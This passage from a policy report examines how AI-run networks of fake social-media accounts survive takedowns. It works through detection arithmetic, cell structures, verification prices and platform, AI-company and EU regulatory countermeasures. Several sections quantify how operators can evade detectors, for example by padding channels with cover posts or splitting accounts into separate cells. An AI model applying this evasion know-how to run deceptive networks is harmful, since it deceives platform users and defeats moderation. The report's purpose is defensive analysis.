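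GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5, which wrote the posts in BotSim and the Telegram test, are also old models, both from 2024. Newer models can probably produce more varied and convincing accounts, which would make it even harder to tell whether a single account is run by AI. It is less clear how much newer models would help a network hide a common goal, because its accounts would still have to promote that goal.

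### No public test of infrastructure signals

None of these experiments tested whether infrastructure signals can reveal an AI-run network. Because these signals don't depend on what accounts post, they matter most when AI-run accounts look human and express opinions that real supporters also hold.

There appears to be no public test of how well platforms detect AI-run networks this way. Meta's reports can't provide a detection rate because they cover only the networks Meta caught. The Zurich experiment comes closest, but it is unclear how much Reddit's filters relied on infrastructure signals.

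Outsiders can't easily run a better test. Platforms ban undisclosed networks of bots, and Qiao and colleagues note that ethical rules severely restrict researchers from releasing disguised bots among real users. A platform could run one by letting an independent team operate a limited number of harmless test accounts without telling the staff who look for fake networks. It would then publish how many of the accounts the staff found, how long that took and how many real users they flagged by mistake.

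## Should the same pattern of survival be expected for AI-run networks?

The same pattern should be expected only in part. Many hyper-active amplifiers survive because they are real people who break no rule, which isn't true of an account that a language model runs under an invented name. But an operator with enough accounts can repost on a large scale without making any of them hyper-active, so a platform could suspend every unusually busy account and leave the network intact. How long the network lasts depends mostly on whether the platform can link the accounts to one another.

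### Which causes of survival carry over?

In the table, "data" means the point rests on observations of AI-run or other fake accounts, or on a test with AI-written campaigns. "Analogy" means it held for other accounts or in other circumstances, and "conjecture" means it rests on reasoning alone.

| Cause of survival | Does it carry over? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Real people break no rule | No, unless real people lend their accounts | Platforms' written rules; conjecture about lent accounts |
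| Platforms fear suspending real users | Yes, perhaps more strongly | Data on detection; analogy for what platforms would do |
| Posts look harmless | Probably | Data that operators post harmless material; conjecture that it prevents suspension |
| Old accounts look trustworthy | Yes, if the operator can get old accounts | Data that operators use them; analogy for the benefit |
| Replacements are cheap | Yes | Data on feasibility and price; conjecture about future scale |

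On an ordinary reading, Meta's and X's rules allow the angry tram resident's account because she is who she claims to be, but an AI-run copy of her would break them from its first post. The exception is what *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls cyborg propaganda, in which real people's accounts post material that an AI system has shaped centrally. If the consultancy sent the resident a new AI-written complaint every morning and she posted it, her account would still be genuine, but how platforms would treat her is a matter of conjecture.

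Fear of suspending real users probably matters more for AI-run accounts, because they are harder to tell from people. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis lowered their threshold far enough to catch most of a quiet campaign, they also flagged one in six real Telegram channels. They did not suspend any accounts, so we can only infer from platforms' general caution that platforms would leave such accounts up. Evidence of shared devices or payments could make that caution unnecessary.

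Heavy reposters may escape moderators because they write so little. An AI-run account can hide by writing a lot, as long as most of it is harmless. In the Telegram test, each planted channel published ten ordinary posts a day about the real news, alongside one or four campaign posts. These cover posts matter because the detector divides the number of matching posts by the channels' output. For two equally busy channels whose only matches are campaign posts, the calculation is:

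score = matching posts / all posts by one channel

With four campaign posts and ten cover posts a day, the score is 4/14, or 0.29. With 45 cover posts it falls to 4/49, or 0.08, about the same as for two channels that publish one campaign post and ten cover posts (1/11, or 0.09). High activity can therefore hide a campaign from this kind of detector. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a good reason to divide by output. When they didn't, large news channels ranked above the campaign because they published so many similar posts about the same events.

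A language model can't change an account's creation date, so operators still have to buy, steal or store old accounts, as many do. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, reports that operators are repurposing old accounts for new campaigns. The belief that age protects these accounts is based on an analogy with ordinary enforcement, in which Twitter suspended new accounts far more often than old ones. A model could also keep a stored account looking active by posting a year of comments about football and the weather, but whether this would help is conjecture.

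Replacing removed accounts is already partly automatic. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that registered accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube without human help, although Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts it created there. They also connected GPT-4o to an image generator and a commercial publishing tool, and this system produced and published posts on every platform in the test without further human work.

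Operators have shown little sign so far of using such tools to multiply their accounts. Two Six Technologies found between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts for each of Russia and China in all three years. However, its method leaves out throwaway accounts that push a single story, where rapid replacement would be easiest to see.

### Ten thousand reposts a day

Suppose an operator wants 10,000 reposts a day on X, and X suspends every account that reposts more than 200 times a day. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found in 2025 that a fake X account costs 1.3 euro cents on average.

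| Accounts | Reposts per account per day | Accounts over the limit | Price of the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 20 | €0.26 |
| 50 | 200 | 0 | €0.65 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | €13 |

The limit catches all of the 20 accounts but none of the 1,000, although the operator is equally active in both cases, because no single account is highly active when the reposts are spread across 1,000. A researcher who ranked accounts by reposts would place the angry resident near the top and the operator's 1,000 accounts far below her.

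Fifty accounts are enough to stay within the limit, but 1,000 can give a single post more reposts. An account can normally have only one repost of a given post in place at a time, so 1,000 accounts can give a post 1,000 reposts, compared with at most 20 from 20 accounts.

But this makes the coordination more visible. Suppose each of the 1,000 accounts reposts ten posts chosen at random from a daily pool of m posts. Each post then gets an average of 10,000/m reposts, and any two accounts have an average of 10 × 10/m = 100/m posts in common.

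| Posts in the daily pool | Average reposts per post | Posts that two accounts have in common per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the accounts draw from a pool of ten posts, they all repost the same things and the network is easy to find. If the pool has 1,000 posts, two accounts share a post only once in ten days, but each post gets too few reposts to look very popular. Limiting each account's activity does not affect the operator's choice of pool size. Comparing what different accounts repost does, because the operator must then accept fewer reposts per post or risk exposure.

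Low activity doesn't guarantee survival either. Reddit's filters hid most of the University of Zurich's accounts, even though the accounts averaged only about 52 comments each in roughly four months, or less than one every two days, calculated from the total in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

On X, activity per account seems to have fallen. Two Six Technologies reports that the Russian and Chinese accounts halved their post volumes between 2024 and 2026 and posted more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if a person were sleeping. This fits the move towards less conspicuous accounts, but the operators did not add enough accounts to keep up the total number of posts. If X suspended the busiest accounts and left the rest, that would also produce some of this trend, so we can't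 be sure that the operators chose it.

### Caught one by one or all together

Now suppose X has a 90 percent chance of catching each of the 1,000 accounts. If catching one doesn't change its chance of catching another, about 100 accounts will survive. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5, so the number of survivors will almost always be between 70 and 130.

If all the accounts depend on one server, X may instead find the server and remove them all. If X has a 90 percent chance of finding it, the expected number of survivors is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

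An operator can choose something in between by dividing the accounts into separate cells with their own servers, devices and payments.

| Arrangement | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive | Chance that all survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent accounts | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 independent cells of 100 accounts | 100 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One linked network | 100 | 90% | 10% |

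With ten cells, the operator keeps at least 100 accounts about two times in three (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). This is much safer than running one linked network, but the operator has to pay for ten sets of everything and avoid mistakes that connect the cells, such as using the same bank card for two of them.

The difference grows if X searches again. A second search with the same success rate would reduce 100 independent survivors to about ten, and a third would leave about one. The linked network's chance of surviving each later search might be much better than one in ten. If X missed it the first time because it can't see the network's server, X will probably miss it again.

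Some real networks have behaved more like the linked case. X left the pro-Trump reply accounts and the Chinese accounts that Meta had named almost untouched for weeks or months, then removed many of them after journalists drew attention to them. Survival rates measured just before these removals would have been much higher than those measured just after. If AI-run networks also tend to survive or disappear as a whole, the average survival rate will be a poor guide to what happens to any one network.

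### Why persistence may get worse

Goldstein and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that language models would make propaganda harder to discover. Investigators had often found networks by noticing that many accounts had pasted the same text. A model could give every account its own wording, which would remove this clue and let a small group look much larger than it is.

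They also compared the cost of writing n usable posts with and without a model:

cost with human writers = n × w / Lₕ

cost with a model = (n / p) × (c + w / Lᵣ)

Here w is the hourly wage, Lₕ is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, Lᵣ is the number of AI-written drafts a person can check in an hour, p is the share of drafts good enough to use, and c is the cost of generating one draft.

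If people earn €15 an hour and write ten posts an hour, a thousand posts cost €1,500. If a model writes the drafts at negligible generating cost and half of them are usable, somebody has to check 2,000 drafts. At 60 drafts an hour, this takes about 33 hours and costs €500. When c is negligible, the model is cheaper whenever Lᵣ/Lₕ is greater than 1/p. Even if only one draft in five is usable, the model is cheaper as long as a person can check more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

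Cheaper personas could indirectly help accounts survive. Goldstein and colleagues note that propagandists may not bother to develop believable personas if they expect platforms to remove them. Suppose a persona takes €20 of staff time to build and is worth 50 cents a day to the operator, so it has to last 40 days to pay for itself. If a model cuts the cost to €2, it has to last only four days, and operators may build believable personas even where accounts don't last long. If believable accounts are also harder to find, more of them will survive.

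In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied tones, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They argue that a single adversary could run thousands of such personas.

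Such a swarm would persist partly because its accounts would resemble people. Their slang would suit each community and their posting rhythms would differ, so detectors that look for suspiciously similar activity might miss them. They would also have time to become accepted members of a community, because software can run without breaks and stay on one task indefinitely. The swarm could test variants of its messages on a very large scale and keep the ones that worked. An operator could use the same method to learn which behaviour leads to suspension. The bots in the DartPost experiment already learned partly from such penalties.

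Some evidence points to the change in behaviour that Schroeder and colleagues expect. For the report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, the company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another, while the newer ones more often commented under posts by journalists and influencers, in language that suited the conversation. The report concludes that small, scattered actions are less likely to be detected. But Cyabra could describe only the accounts it had found, so its comparison doesn't show how many others went undetected or how long they lasted.

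Most of the case is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say they distinguish documented trends from projections, and that the effects of swarms will depend on platform design, market incentives and political choices. Their main historical example is from 2016, when 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this to illustrate the limits of human operators, which AI could overcome. But if the problem was instead that most people weren't interested, cheaper and more durable accounts would not solve it.

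### Why it may not

An operator that controls a thousand accounts is a single point of failure, because stopping the operator can stop all the accounts at once. A thousand real enthusiasts don't have this weakness. Even the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe would periodically synchronise with a central node. In the campaigns that Olejnik and colleagues simulate, a manager that never appears on the platform sends the accounts private guidance. Investigators who find such a centre don't have to recognise each account by its posts.

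Reddit did not know about the Zurich experiment until after it ended, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It could then ban even the accounts that its filters had missed, because the researchers had revealed themselves, which a political operator would not do.

A shared dependency is not always a single point of failure, since an operator that loses access to one company's model can switch to another. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents could adapt locally between contacts with the centre. Nobody has documented a network that does this for months, but if one could, its accounts might keep running after the operator's arrest until somebody stopped paying for the server.

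New accounts also have little reach, and AI doesn't give them followers. Two Six Technologies found that the typical Russian or Chinese account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 reactions per post, some from other inauthentic accounts. One of their posts drew about as many reactions as 50 to 1,100 posts from a typical account. They also wrote much of the material that the others spread. An operator could replace thousands of small amplifiers in a week but would struggle to replace these larger accounts.

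Many operators don't seem interested in sophistication. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the research company Graphika, revisited the predictions of Goldstein and colleagues and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence operations but that their quality remained low. Operators published stiff synthetic presenters, near-identical headlines and articles that still contained instructions to the model. Leaked documents suggested that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, wanted to run sophisticated AI campaigns on a large scale, but the report found no compelling evidence of such a campaign.

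Graphika's review ends in November 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were more successful than most of Graphika's cases. But people did most of the work in those operations, so they aren't examples of a durable AI-run network either.

Operators with better models may still use crude spam if it is rewarded. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in Australia, *Capture the Narrative*, in which 108 student teams used language models to influence a simulated election. Each team could run up to 40 bots, and the bots made 7.07 million posts in total, an average of at least about 58 per bot per day. The scoring rewarded likes and reposts as well as changes of opinion, and some teams that had planned subtle persuasion switched to spam.

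Vassar and colleagues say that most teams put volume first, although only seven of the 44 students who described their methods explicitly mentioned such a switch. The competition also had no defenders looking for bots, so hyper-activity was less risky than it would be on a platform that enforces its rules. The students' choices suggest that AI-run accounts will still be hyper-active where volume is rewarded and enforcement is weak. If so, platforms that are good at removing crude spam would keep removing many AI-run accounts.

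### When the source is gone and the posts continue

Real people may go on spreading an AI-run network's material after a platform has removed every account in it. In the simulated Telegram network, ordinary channels that saw the campaign's posts forwarded them at most five times in any run, but published between 24 and 50 posts of their own that restated its claims. Removing the campaign's channels would not remove those posts. The simulated channels were unusually alike, so these numbers may not apply to real ones. But the tram resident, who has read the engineer's cost estimate and believes it, could also keep repeating it for years after the platform removes the engineer's account.

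To tell an independent supporter from an amplifier, researchers can look for an event that affects the operator but not the people its accounts claim to be. If the accounts stop, return or change subject together after such an event, they probably depend on the same operator, because independent supporters would mostly carry on as before.

Iran's internet shutdowns provided a test of this kind. UK Defence Journal's *Fiona and Iran's role in the Scottish independence debate* reports that hundreds of X accounts posing as supporters of Scottish independence went silent on 13 June 2025. The same personas returned 16 days later and added praise for Iran to their Scottish slogans. When Iran disconnected itself again in January 2026, UK Defence Journal reported that the accounts again stopped almost simultaneously. People in Scotland had no reason to stop posting during an Iranian shutdown, which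 suggests that the accounts were run from Iran.

The second silence is better evidence than the first, because researchers who search for accounts that stopped on a particular day will find some by chance. The journal had followed a sample of these accounts for months, Iran International reports, so it could see whether they stopped again. If one real account in ten would happen to be silent during a given shutdown, and the accounts act independently, the chance that five accounts chosen in advance would all be silent is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

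The accounts used AI-generated profile pictures, but it is unclear whether a language model wrote their posts. The shutdown stopped them only temporarily. X had evidently left many of them active during the first outage, and the operator resumed using them when the connection came back.

An account that keeps posting during a shutdown may still belong to the operator. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes how Iran gave selected users internet access while most of the country was cut off, and how networks of these users' accounts kept posting on X. An AI-run network could also keep posting if its software ran on a server in another country.

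For such a network, researchers would need an event that affects the software or the person paying for it, such as the seizure of a server or the end of a contract. If the tram consultancy loses its client, its forty amplifiers will probably all stop posting about the tram within days, while the resident continues. The consultancy could hide the change by retiring its accounts gradually, but it would have to keep running them without being paid.

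## What could platforms do besides removing accounts?

The forty tram amplifiers exist because a client pays the consultancy and new accounts are cheap, and suspending them changes neither. A platform could also act against the consultancy, make new accounts more expensive, or give each repost less weight. There is little public evidence of how well most of these measures work against live networks, and all of them can harm real users.

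### Pursuing the operator

If X traces the forty amplifiers to two phones and one bank card, it can suspend the accounts and also refuse new ones from those phones or that card. The consultancy then has to replace the phones and the card as well as the accounts.

In a preliminary finding, the European Commission criticised the online marketplace Temu for penalising individual stores instead of the traders behind them (Rijo, 2026, *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*). A trader who ran several stores could lose one and keep selling through the others. A marketplace can compare traders' bank details because it pays them, but an amplifier can repost on X for years without giving it any payment details.

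Device bans also block people who share a library computer or buy a used phone. A well-funded operator can avoid the bans by using separate devices and proxies, as the Iranian operation in Meta's 2026 report tried to do.

Courts can go further than platforms. US investigators seized two internet domains from the Russian bot farm, which X could not have done. Lawsuits should work best against a domestic consultancy with a registered name and money to lose, and worst against operators whose government protects them. People can use the same legal powers to unmask an anonymous critic, so judges should require good evidence of deception before ordering a platform to identify anyone.

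### Making accounts dearer

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code texted to their phone. SIM farms, businesses with thousands of SIM cards, sell these verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

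The figures below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and are averages for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

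What an operator pays also depends on how long its accounts last:

monthly cost = price × live accounts × 30 / mean lifetime in days

The tram consultancy needs about 670 verifications a month to keep forty amplifiers running if each lasts 1.8 days. These would cost $67 at the British price and about $3,300 at the Japanese price. If each account lasts 90 days, the monthly cost falls to $1.30 or $66. High verification prices therefore add much more to an operator's costs when the platform already removes its accounts quickly.

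The consultancy can also buy accounts registered abroad. An account registered in Russia can discuss American elections on Facebook without most readers noticing. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator there needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations drove the increase, although they can't tell from prices who was buying. National SIM rules would probably protect messaging apps better than X. X now shows an account's country, but many vendors sell ways to get around such labels.

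Whether making accounts more expensive reduces the number of fake ones is less certain. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, thinks high prices probably suppress malicious activity, but the price data don't measure how many fake accounts are in use. Britain's law against SIM farms, passed in April 2025, may provide a test. A Russian ban on registering accounts for third parties led vendors to stop selling Russian verifications, but vendors in Russia kept selling verifications for other countries.

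Platforms can raise the price of a working fake account by rejecting suspicious phone numbers. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with numbers from one large provider and over 90 percent with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from whether the provider used virtual numbers, which many platforms have learnt to block, or physical SIM cards. If both providers charged the same and gave no refunds, a working account would cost more than four times as much with the first provider.

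But fake accounts can sell for less than the price of verifying one by text message. The index lists an X verification at about $0.10, while Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found fake X accounts for 1.3 euro cents. Some sellers may have a cheaper method or be selling off old accounts, and stricter SIM rules would not affect accounts that already exist.

Requiring photo identification for SIM cards also lets the phone company, and potentially the state, identify who owns each number. That is a serious risk for dissidents, and people without identity documents may be unable to get a phone at all.

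### Making each repost count for less

X could limit each account to two reposts of the same post. This would have prevented all 8.7 million cases that Toya and colleagues counted of an account reposting the same post at least three times. The limit would harm hardly any real users. But the benefit may be small, because heavily repeated posts did not generally reach more people than similar posts, and a spammer could paste the text into a new post instead.

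A broader measure would reduce the weight of very active accounts in recommendations. Suppose the ranking software counts the first 20 reposts a day in full, but gives an account that makes more than 20 only 20 points to divide among them:

weight of each repost = min(1, 20 / reposts that day)

| Who reposts | Reposts per day | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 accounts, 500 times each | 10,000 | 400 |
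| 1,000 accounts, 10 times each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The angry resident | 400 | 20 |

The rule is poorly targeted as a defence against AI-run networks. It cuts the weight of the 20 busy accounts by 96 percent but doesn't reduce the weight of the 1,000 quiet ones. It also cuts the weight of the resident's account by 95 percent, although she has deceived nobody.

A better-targeted option would be to give less weight to accounts that nearly always repost the same things. If a group of such accounts counted as the square root of its size, forty amplifiers would have the weight of about six independent users. Forty members of a fan club or trade union who repost the same things would also lose weight, but they would keep their accounts and their followers would still see their posts.

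Counting an account's reposts for less is a milder penalty than suspension, so a platform can reasonably apply it on weaker evidence. But even a low error rate would affect many real users, and they can't appeal a penalty they don't know about. A platform that uses such a rule should tell the users it affects.

### Changing who gets paid

X shares advertising revenue with some users, and Elmas argues that this has rewarded bot farms. X could hold each day's earnings for 90 days and cancel them if it suspends the user's account for inauthentic behaviour during that time.

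Suppose a fake account earns €1 a day and faces the same risk of suspension every day, so that it lasts 30 days on average. Without the delay it earns €30 before it disappears. With the delay, it is paid only for days on which it will survive another 90:

€30 × e^(−90/30) = €1.49

That would ruin a business that spends more than €1.49 on each account. Genuine users would eventually receive all their earnings, but a three-month wait is hard on anyone who pays rent from that income. A mistaken suspension would cost a genuine user three months' earnings, so X would need a quick appeal process.

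Platform payouts matter only to operators who want them. A client pays the tram consultancy, and most of the reply spammers that X's Nikita Bier described hoped technology companies would pay them.

### Proof of a distinct person

A platform could ask for proof that each account, or each small group of accounts, belongs to a different person. In a privacy-preserving version, a bank or government office checks an applicant once and issues a digital credential. The applicant's phone can then prove to X that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also produces a code that is always the same on X but different on Reddit. This lets X detect when someone uses one credential for too many accounts, without learning the person's name or finding their Reddit account.

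X allows each user up to ten accounts, so an operator with 1,000 accounts would need 100 people's credentials. If people rented out their credentials for €20 a month each, the operator would pay €2,000 a month, compared with a one-off €13 for the accounts alone. Each person the operator recruited could also expose the scheme.

The credential proves that a person exists, but not that the person writes the posts. Students could lend theirs to the tram consultancy, and a government could issue credentials to people who don't exist. The scheme would exclude people without documents, and a careless or hostile issuer could destroy the anonymity that the cryptography was meant to protect.

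The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to verify users, according to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) from UKE, Poland's communications regulator. The *2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), an EU code that companies can choose to sign, stresses the importance of not prohibiting anonymous or pseudonymous accounts. A voluntary credential would be compatible with both. X could let everyone post but count only credentialed accounts in its public repost totals, though anonymous users would lose some influence.

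### Leads from AI companies and other platforms

An AI company can see when a customer asks for forty complaints about a tram, and X can see the accounts that post them. If only the AI company bans the customer, the accounts stay up, as they did when Anthropic banned the commercial operator.

The ban would be more useful if the AI company also gave X samples of the text its model wrote for the banned customer. X could search for posts with the same meaning and check the devices used by the accounts that posted them. Sharing only banned customers' material would limit the intrusion on customers' privacy, but AI companies would still have to inspect private requests, and they could mistake a charity's campaign for an influence operation.

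In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) notes that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, which subjects it to the Act's rules on systemic risk. It is unclear how far a search engine's duties extend to writing posts for fake accounts.

Platforms have a mixed record of acting on one another's leads. In 2023 Meta named hundreds of accounts and web domains linked to operations from China, Turkey, Iran and Russia. A week later, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, checked the accounts on other platforms. Reddit had removed 95 percent, TikTok 62 percent, Medium 40 percent and X 10 percent, while 11 platforms had removed none. TikTok's figure had been lower before The Guardian reported on the accounts. A week is a short time to investigate, but Reddit acted within it despite having the longest list, 62 accounts.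 X was also slow to act on a later Meta list that Stanford tracked, which makes lack of time a less convincing excuse.

Signatories of the *2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation* promise to share information about operations that span several platforms, including when operators move from one to another, and to report how many actions resulted. Each company should still check the evidence itself, because if X copied all of Meta's decisions, someone whom Meta had mistaken for an amplifier would lose both accounts.

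### The American dispute over censorship

In the United States, the argument is partly about whether government officials may contribute leads. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy, released documents from the department's Global Engagement Center, a now-dismantled office for countering foreign propaganda. Rogers claimed they proved that the centre was "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, according to a September 2026 essay by DiResta.

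The concern behind this charge is reasonable. The US constitution severely limits the government's power to suppress lawful speech. Officials could get around those limits by sending names to researchers, who pass them to a platform, which removes the accounts. This could work without an explicit order, because a company that fears regulators may feel it has to act on a tip.

DiResta helped run the alleged proxy, the Election Integrity Partnership. She replies that the centre sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform. She writes that none of the tips asked for anyone to be censored, and that the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them.

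Fifteen tips are hard to reconcile with a large censorship programme. DiResta is defending her own work, but readers can check her count against the full documents, which she links to and which Congress had released three years earlier. Her count doesn't show how much pressure a company feels when a tip comes from the government.

Rogers and DiResta both favour exposing foreign operations. Rogers welcomed X's announcement about the Chinese bot farm as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta objects that X implied it had removed the accounts, which is not counterspeech, and that Twitter used to disclose more about such removals. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84 percent had received no likes. She warns that without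 such data, politicians can use a foreign network that nobody read to dismiss Americans' real opposition to data centres.

A takedown would silence a real person if it mistakenly removed the angry tram resident, but not if it removed the account of an invented American run from China. To let outsiders test the charge of censorship, platforms could publish every government tip, with private details removed, along with what they did about it and why. Outsiders could then count how often a tip led a platform to remove a real person's account.

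### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, these platforms must assess at least once a year how their services might harm elections, public security and fundamental rights, among other things. The assessment must cover manipulation through "inauthentic use or automated exploitation". Platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, which may include changing how they recommend content or enforce their rules.

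The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't specify how many fake accounts a platform may miss, so a company can comply without removing every network. If the European Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Enforcement against political manipulation has been slow. In December 2024 the European Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok after Romania's presidential election. The announcement, reproduced in *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, refers to "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of TikTok's recommendations. Almost two years later, the Commission was still asking the company for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

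Platforms could verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks, as the European Commission suggests in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026). The Commission criticises Meta for neither introducing nor adjusting tools to catch the fake accounts behind large volumes of scam advertisements. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding. Verifying advertisers would not stop amplifiers that never buy an advertisement.

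In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that one ground was X's paid blue checkmark, which deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams. Another was X's inadequate archive of advertisements. The third, which matters most for studying takedowns, concerned researchers' access to public data and accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*.

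Under the decision, platforms may not use high prices to restrict research or ban scraping by contract, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. X has since promised eligible researchers free access. The European Commission gave X six months from July to carry out its action plan, although the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The US government has announced that it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

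Access to platforms' research tools may not be enough to study amplifiers. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around two elections, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35 percent of the posts. A tool with that threshold would miss most of the amplifiers studied in this field, which typically have few followers. On TikTok, 17.7 to 23.3 percent of posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. A researcher who starts after a takedown may therefore find little of the network left to study.

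The Act has a separate route to internal data, and the European Commission (2025) published detailed rules for it in July 2025. In principle, approved researchers could use this route to study infrastructure signals. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

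### What a platform should publish after a takedown

To judge a takedown, outsiders need to know what happened to every account the platform linked to the network, including those it left up. The platform should finalize the list of these accounts on the day of the takedown. If the list includes only removed accounts, the survival rate will be close to zero by definition.

It should divide the accounts by role and by how much they reposted in one fixed week before the takedown. A fixed week avoids the survivorship bias of lifetime totals. It should then report how many are active after 30, 90 and 365 days, how many it restored on appeal, and how many replacement accounts it found. A report on an invented network might look like this:

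| Group | Accounts identified | Active after 30 days | Active after 90 days | Active after 365 days | Replacements found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Busiest tenth of amplifiers | 100 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Other amplifiers | 900 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 300 |

The platform could accurately report that 97 percent of the accounts were gone after a year. That figure would not show that the busiest amplifiers survived 3.6 times as often as the others (8 percent against 2.2 percent), or that the operator had at some point replaced almost a third of the network.

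Platforms have to measure reach for the whole network, including any accounts that replace the ones removed. If 50,000 different people saw the network's posts in the week before the takedown, 5,000 in a week one month later and 30,000 in a week one year later, the takedown worked well at first but much of its effect wore off. The EU code already calls for companies to report views and interactions before and after they act, but by country and type of manipulation, so the totals may not show what happened to any one network.

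Reach also changes with the news. A platform could separate the effect of a takedown from that of the news by removing a randomly chosen half of a network's unconnected clusters one week before the rest, then comparing the two halves during that week. The platform would have to leave known fake accounts up for the extra week, which would be hard to justify just before an election.

The platform can do all of this without publishing names. It can release the counts to everyone and give approved researchers copies of the posts, saved before removal. Naming the accounts left up would warn the operator which ones the platform was watching, and some of those accounts may belong to people like the tram resident.
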